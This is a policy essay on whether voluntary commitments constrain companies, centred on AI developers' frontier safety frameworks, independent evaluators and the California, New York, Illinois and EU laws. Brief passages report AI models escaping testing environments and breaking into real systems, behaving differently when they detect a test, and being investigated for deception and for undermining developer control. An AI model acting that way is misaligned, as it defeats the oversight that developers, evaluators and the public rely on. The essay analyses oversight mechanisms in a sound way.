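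A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by nonmembers and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Membership raised pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year over the same period.

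Yet in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that membership in the program reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or about 69 percent. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can shut its plant for months, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The program may therefore have helped companies do something they already had good reason to do. People who seek a limit on a technology are usually asking for something more like a cut in emissions.

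These results predate the mid-2000s, when the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. An auditor can establish that a plant has procedures for managing its emissions, but the certificate does not limit those emissions. Still, certified plants may pollute less. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also uses outside auditors. It found that, among more than 3,000 US facilities, certified ones cut their emissions more than others, after accounting for past pollution and compliance. It is therefore plausible that audits improved Responsible Care, though chemical companies that had to be certified to stay in their trade association may have responded differently from companies that chose certification.

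Government inspectors may matter more than private auditors. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studies factories covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under a federal policy, companies could receive lower penalties if they looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. The paper examines which companies complied better with the law after signing up.

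Companies were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. A company threatened with a penalty may promise whatever makes the threat go away, while regular inspections make a promise harder to neglect after it is made.

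This is reason to doubt that a company will keep a promise it made to head off a bill after the bill has failed. The comparison is loose, because Short and Toffel studied threats to enforce existing law, and the companies already had legal duties on air pollution. A company that promises to consult may have no underlying duty for an inspector to check.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large US companies. They committed themselves to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The pledge set no numerical targets and gave none of these groups a right to enforce it.

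Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signatories whether their boards had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said their boards had not. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that executives would have sought board approval for a major change in how their companies operated, so the executives probably did not regard the statement as one.

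Two years later, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* examined the corporate documents of more than 100 signatories. Companies that revised their governance guidelines generally did not improve the standing of employees or communities in them. When shareholders proposed steps to put the statement into effect, most companies replied that they did not need to change anything.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that signatories of the statement had broken environmental and labor laws more often than other companies in their industries. Larger companies attract more inspections, which may account for some of the difference, but the result does not support the argument that signatories had nothing to change because they were already unusually responsible, for example in how they treated employees. Signatories may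 still have changed in ways that corporate documents would not record, such as a manager listening more carefully to a supplier.

### A data center in Michigan

In 2025, the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, to rezone farmland for a data center campus that would serve OpenAI and Oracle. Residents spoke against it at public meetings, and in September the township board voted 4–1 to refuse.

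Related Digital and the landowners sued over the refusal, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled in October rather than risk losing in court. The settlement allowed the developer to build but required it to limit noise, use a cooling system that recirculates its water and pay about $14 million toward farmland preservation, fire departments and community projects. Because the settlement is a court judgment, the township can enforce it, unlike a promise made at a public meeting.

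The payments were small, about 0.2 percent of the cost of a project that the developer valued at more than $7 billion. Still, the township would have had little to bargain with if its board had only been able to comment on the plan. The board's power to refuse forced the developer to sue or negotiate, and the risk of losing the lawsuit limited what the township could ask for.

Opponents had less influence over the electricity supply. They and Michigan's attorney general wanted the state's utility regulator to hold a contested case on the power contracts, in which they could have called for evidence and questioned witnesses. The regulator instead held an online public hearing in early December. Many speakers objected, but the regulator approved the contracts with conditions about two weeks later. Construction went ahead on a campus of three buildings, each planned at about 550,000 square feet.

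In Howell Township, also in southeastern Michigan, residents opposed to another large data center did get a six-month moratorium, which the township board adopted in November 2025. The developer withdrew its application the following month. It could apply again elsewhere or after the moratorium, but in the meantime it had no permission to build.

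## What do AI companies' safety frameworks oblige them to do?

Saline Township's board could refuse to rezone farmland for a data center, but it had no say over the AI models that would run there. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. The largest have published frontier safety frameworks describing how they will decide. Some laws now require certain developers to have a framework, but each company still writes its own.

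Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Since then it has let outsiders see more of how it decides, but it still makes the decision itself.

### How a framework works

A framework begins with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

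The company then runs evaluations to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers might compare how well novices plan a dangerous experiment with and without the model's help. Evaluations can miss an ability if testers prompt the model badly or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

If a model has crossed the threshold, the company needs safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers against weapons misuse. These are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

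At Anthropic, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose a majority of its directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must also approve the risk assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. The same two people propose changes to the policy, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and nobody else has a vote on either the decision or the changes.

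### What happens if the safeguards are not ready?

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each type of risk. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

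| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | It may go ahead in most cases, but must publish its view of the risks and why the benefits justify them | It may not deploy a "High" model, and must halt development of a "Critical" one until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may not release the model until an internal body accepts the safety case |
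| **Effect of competitors** | It must delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safeguards | It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Its security measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |

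The conditions OpenAI attached to its exception require it to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. The duty does not apply if Anthropic is in a close race and one of its rivals is careless, which is probably the case that worries people most.

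OpenAI and Google DeepMind made stronger written promises, since each ruled out some releases. But at all three companies, the people who judge a model's safeguards work for the same organization as the people who want to release it.

### The pause commitment and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for pathogens. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable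 levels."

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic's own models would add little to the overall risk. The exception no longer required an imminent catastrophe or prior consultation with governments, though Anthropic promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and urge the US government to regulate.

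Anthropic made smaller changes after finding that it had missed some of its own requirements. Its log of policy updates lists four shortfalls from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Other tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to catch a dangerous ability before a model six times larger could acquire it. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. In version 2.0 of the policy, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

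Both changes had reasonable arguments behind them. Testing every three months left staff less time to improve the tests, and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. Still, Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to relax requirements it had failed to meet.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On May 14, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

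### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are in the second category, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The new policy added three procedures. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also maintain a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as public but "not hard commitments." And it must have an outside organization review any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. For this purpose, a model was highly capable if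 it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic replaced a substantive standard with commitments to follow a process, apart from a narrow duty to delay. Both versions of its safety framework were voluntary, but the old one gave staff and outsiders a clear test of whether the company had kept its word.

### The argument for dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a post about version 3.0. His main arguments were about collective action, perverse incentives and honesty.

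Several companies can build dangerous models. According to the collective action argument, if only the careful ones pause, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence on how the technology develops.

Whether one developer's pause reduces catastrophic risk depends on how much influence that developer has on the others. Suppose four developers each add 2 points to some measure of risk, for a total of 8. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 6. But if the other three each become 0.8 points riskier without its research and example, the total rises to 8.4. If they each become only 0.5 points riskier, the total is 7.5, which is still lower than before the pause. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to keep developing AI has a strong incentive to believe it is large.

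*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers some evidence that Anthropic influences other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Safety practices could plausibly spread this way, but that does not settle the argument about pausing, since a firm promise to pause might also attract recruits.

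The argument about perverse incentives is that if crossing a threshold would force a company into an expensive pause, the people who evaluate its models will be under pressure to conclude that a model has not crossed it, or that weak safeguards are good enough. If no pause would follow, they may describe the danger more frankly.

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. This supports Karnofsky's concern, but it also means Anthropic withdrew the commitment just as it was becoming harder to keep.

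Anthropic could have dealt with the same problem by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, much as an arbitrator interprets a union contract. It wrote in version 3.0 that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but noted that no established organizations or procedures existed for reviewing its risk reports. That is a good reason to begin cautiously, but Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment while gradually handing the decision to outside reviewers.

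Karnofsky's argument about honesty is stronger. If Anthropic's leaders did not expect to pause while competitors continued, leaving the promise in place would have misled everyone who relied on it, including legislators deciding whether they needed a law. The 2024 exception had already given anyone who read the footnotes reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause alone.

Critics replied that a commitment is valuable because it holds when keeping it becomes difficult. Chris Painter, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told *Time* that the change was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever prompting a warning. The repeal also makes cooperation between AI companies harder. Anthropic's remaining duty to delay depends partly on evidence that competitors are behaving safely, and competitors now have less reason to trust each other's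 pledges.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, gave the new policy a mixed review. One can value the risk reports and still regret the loss of the commitment to pause, because Anthropic could have adopted the reports without dropping that commitment. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, having to pause while less careful developers went ahead, had "not yet arisen."

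### Four more versions in five months

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its safety framework that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The change did not restrict the company, which had always had that freedom.

Later that month, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The Trust can now ask for an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers and must brief it regularly. This makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer or avoid review. But the Trust still cannot use the policy to block a model unless the company's argument depends on the risks other developers impose, in which case the Trust's approval is required.

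Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the new definition, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Because the new definition requires less harm but more ability, it is hard to say whether the threshold became stricter overall.

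In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework changed the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines which models count as highly capable. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling means achieving two years of ordinary progress in one. If developers normally make models the equivalent of 9 times larger each year, through more computing power and better methods, then doubling the pace would mean

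9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic specified that its threshold is crossed only if overall progress speeds up. If progress would have slowed to half its normal pace but AI tools brought it back to normal, the tools would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at the same rate, whereas it wanted the threshold to detect a runaway acceleration. The distinction is coherent, but it lets AI do a great deal of the company's research before the threshold applies.

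The same update restricted who sees the unredacted risk reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and the others get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The update also requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version.

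METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it said the models might plausibly have already crossed. AP (2026) reported that a separate METR assessment found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That increase does not automatically mean the threshold has been crossed, because some of it might come from more staff or computing power. METR can publish its disagreement, but under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

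### Google's banned applications

Google also replaced a substantive promise with a process. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company then published AI principles, including a list of applications it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies that violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

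Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, the company promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

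Under the old principles, an employee could have objected to a project simply because it was for weapons. The employee now has to argue under the new principles that the oversight or due diligence was inadequate. That is harder to establish, and managers can fix such problems without dropping the project.

The old list constrained Google less than its wording suggests. Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract in 2022, while the list was still in force, and it decided for itself which military uses counted as weapons. We don't know how many projects it turned down because of the list. The employees whose protests led to the list had no contract requiring Google to keep it.

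### Have frameworks changed what companies release?

The best evidence that these frameworks affect what companies do comes from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had published its plans for these safeguards seven months earlier, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time and limits on employees' access to model weights. Because the policy tied the release of a more capable model to the safeguards, staff had a deadline for building them.

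Anthropic might have added some of the same protections without a framework, because a company whose chatbot helped someone build a biological weapon would face lawsuits and perhaps criminal investigations. OpenAI added safeguards in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. It also had a framework, so its example doesn't show what either company would have done without one. The frameworks probably affected the timing and thoroughness of the safeguards more than whether the companies adopted any.

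Anthropic's latest delay was more dramatic but is weaker evidence. On November 30, 2026, the company postponed the release of new frontier models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

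The company made a costly decision to wait for safeguards, as the 2023 policy had promised it would. But Amodei did not attribute the decision to the current policy. One of the concerns was unauthorized hacking, which is not among the policy's four thresholds. That summer, models from several companies had escaped their testing environments, and some had broken into real systems. So the company had strong reasons to wait even without a framework, and it could have released the model despite its concerns if it had judged the benefits large enough.

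The roadmap is a smaller test of whether a goal with no penalty for missing it can influence a company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of its bug bounty participants by January 1, 2027, and Anthropic finished in October 2026. The deadline and the clear comparison make this more informative than a promise to "improve testing," though Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result itself.

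Companies have failed to keep other promises. In May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by then, promised to finish it within three months and missed that deadline as well. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, but the company disputed the accusation.

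In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act independently for long periods. There is no arbitrator to settle such disputes, so the company's own interpretation normally prevails.

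### Scoring the pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept eight pledges they made in 2023, such as letting outsiders test their systems and protecting model weights. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

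The study counted only what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well could still score zero if it kept its methods secret, as security staff might recommend. But secrecy also makes it hard for people relying on the pledge to tell whether the company has any safeguards.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best part of every competitor's framework would have reached only 52 percent. These scores describe what companies promised, so a company with a vague framework could still behave carefully. Neither study can estimate what the companies would have done if they had made no promises.

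### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. This could correct a serious weakness in the frameworks, since outsiders had generally seen only what the companies chose to show them.

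Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun this work. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the assessments.

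METR's first assessment under such terms was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust but cannot check the reasoning.

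*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the October announcement, argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to AI companies' staff to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The last point is true of any voluntary arrangement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors represent a government that can order a bank to change its practices.

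METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold suggests that it is more independent than Gyges feared. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, may find independence harder, because it plans to build a large business on evaluating AI companies and so has a reason to avoid offending them. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

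OpenAI announced a more limited program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to take part. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them.

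The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of them can read employees' internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee could not easily use this route to report a problem without managers knowing.

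OpenAI responded that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo did win a right it considered essential, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It can at least warn readers if OpenAI refuses to show it something important.

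Published findings can build support for regulation. NPR reported that METR's findings on how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation. Voluntary access thus strengthened the demand for a binding limit by giving its supporters evidence they could not have collected themselves. Amodei has also called for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to remove them after an unwelcome report.

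For now, the evaluators can influence a release only by persuading someone else to act, because the companies' frameworks leave release decisions to company leaders. At OpenAI, they could try to persuade the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the framework's requirements.

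## When does the law turn a voluntary process into an obligation?

When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, California already had a law that penalizes AI developers for breaking their own safety plans. The law did not prevent the withdrawal, because developers may change their plans if they publish the new version and give a reason. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. European Union regulators have more power and can order a company to withdraw a model. No AI law gives the US government that power, but in June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, ten days after announcing a voluntary review program.

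### Why require a plan instead of setting a limit?

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained why a government might require companies to plan. A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a smokestack, or limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. It can also require each company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

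Requiring a technology works best when companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and limiting the result works best when the regulator can measure it cheaply. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when neither is true, as in food processing. Sausage makers and fish canneries face different hazards, and an inspector cannot test every can. US rules therefore require many food companies to find the points where contamination could occur, set controls such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records that inspectors can check.

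In the call center example, anyone with a sample of recordings can count the software's errors, so a limit on the error rate is practical. Catastrophic risks from AI are much harder to measure before a release, and developers' models and safeguards differ and change quickly. The theory therefore favors planning for these risks.

Planning works less well when safety mainly benefits people outside the company. A food company that poisons its customers loses them, so it has its own reasons to follow a good plan. The chemical industry's voluntary program seems to have reduced accidents, which damage a company's own plants, but not pollution. When a company's interests differ from the public's, the regulator has to check the plan and whether the company follows it. But a regulator that knew too little to write a good limit may also be unable to recognize a bad plan.

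Planning requirements can change what companies do. Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases fell more in the 14 states that required pollution prevention plans. Federal law already made the plants report their releases, so regulators and neighbors could see the results. There are no comparable figures for how much catastrophic risk an AI company has avoided.

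### California's SB 53

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

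The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before deployment. The law does not set a minimum for any of these. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and its justification, so it can apparently make the change before explaining it. The law does not make clear which version the company must follow until then.

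Only the state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this law in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. A judge could in principle settle the dispute over what OpenAI's framework meant, but only if the attorney general sues. The law gives no official the power to block a model.

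The bill was weakened before it passed. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Late amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step but objects that it includes no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. A company could also publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

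Penalizing broken promises can encourage companies to promise less. A company that promises to test its models every month but runs ten tests in a year has broken its framework, while a competitor that promises one test and runs it has complied. Companies can reduce the risk of penalties by keeping their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its better-known policy voluntary.

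The ban on false statements partly closes this gap, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company claims to screen every conversation for weapons requests but doesn't, it may be liable even if its framework never mentions screening. The law also protects employees who handle safety incidents if they report a violation, which makes it harder to hide a false claim.

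### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a binding limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to keep such a model off the market. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

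The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with a law much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited the earlier version as an example of the safety standard that California lacked.

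The replacement has no ban on unreasonable risk and no injunctions. As in California, a developer can weaken its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* confirms. Three violations could therefore cost a company at most

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million,

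compared with $70 million under the original act.

New York kept a requirement that resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership, office addresses and contacts, and the law does not let the state reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The new state office that receives these statements can write further reporting rules, so it can learn more about developers without new legislation.

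Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. It goes beyond the other two laws by requiring independent audits to check compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin on January 1, 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires developers to give auditors unredacted documents and anything else the auditors reasonably need. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

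The auditor determines whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This should make it harder for a company to claim a safeguard it doesn't have. But the auditor does not decide whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises one weak test a year and carries it out, it should pass that part of the audit. The company can also weaken its framework under the same 30-day rule, and the penalties are fines like New York's.

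### The European code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but it explains how to meet legal duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk whether or not they sign. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

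Signatories write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and update it when necessary. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and agree not to release a model, or continue developing it, if the risk is unacceptable. A company may revise its framework, but it must show the AI Office the changes and remains legally required to reduce systemic risk. If it deletes a safeguard from its framework, the Commission can still argue that the company needs it, whereas an American developer that does the same may have no remaining duty under the state AI laws to provide that safeguard.

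Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is €600 million.

| | May the company weaken its plan? | Can officials block a model under the law? | Maximum fine for breaking the plan |
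|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | Yes, under the same rule | No, apart from the filing requirement | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois, from 2028** | Yes, under the same rule | No, apart from a similar filing requirement | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **European Union** | Yes, but it must still reduce systemic risk as the AI Act requires | Yes | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, if the breach also violates the AI Act |

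The European rules come closest to a binding limit, because an official outside the company can overrule its judgment about what is safe. To use that power, the Commission has to be willing to act against a company whose products millions of Europeans use, and it has to know enough about a model to defend its decision in court.

### The American voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a framework under which AI developers may give the federal government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Officials can examine the models for cybersecurity and national security risks. A classified testing process determines which models the framework covers. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement,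 as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes.

Just Security noted that the order did not invoke any statute that could support mandatory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. But the administration already had another statute it could use. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes an article by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic had to shut the models down worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality.

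The government acted over a claim that users could get around the model's safeguards. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote that the government gave customers no notice and followed no formal process, and that Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The models returned on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to approved US organizations.

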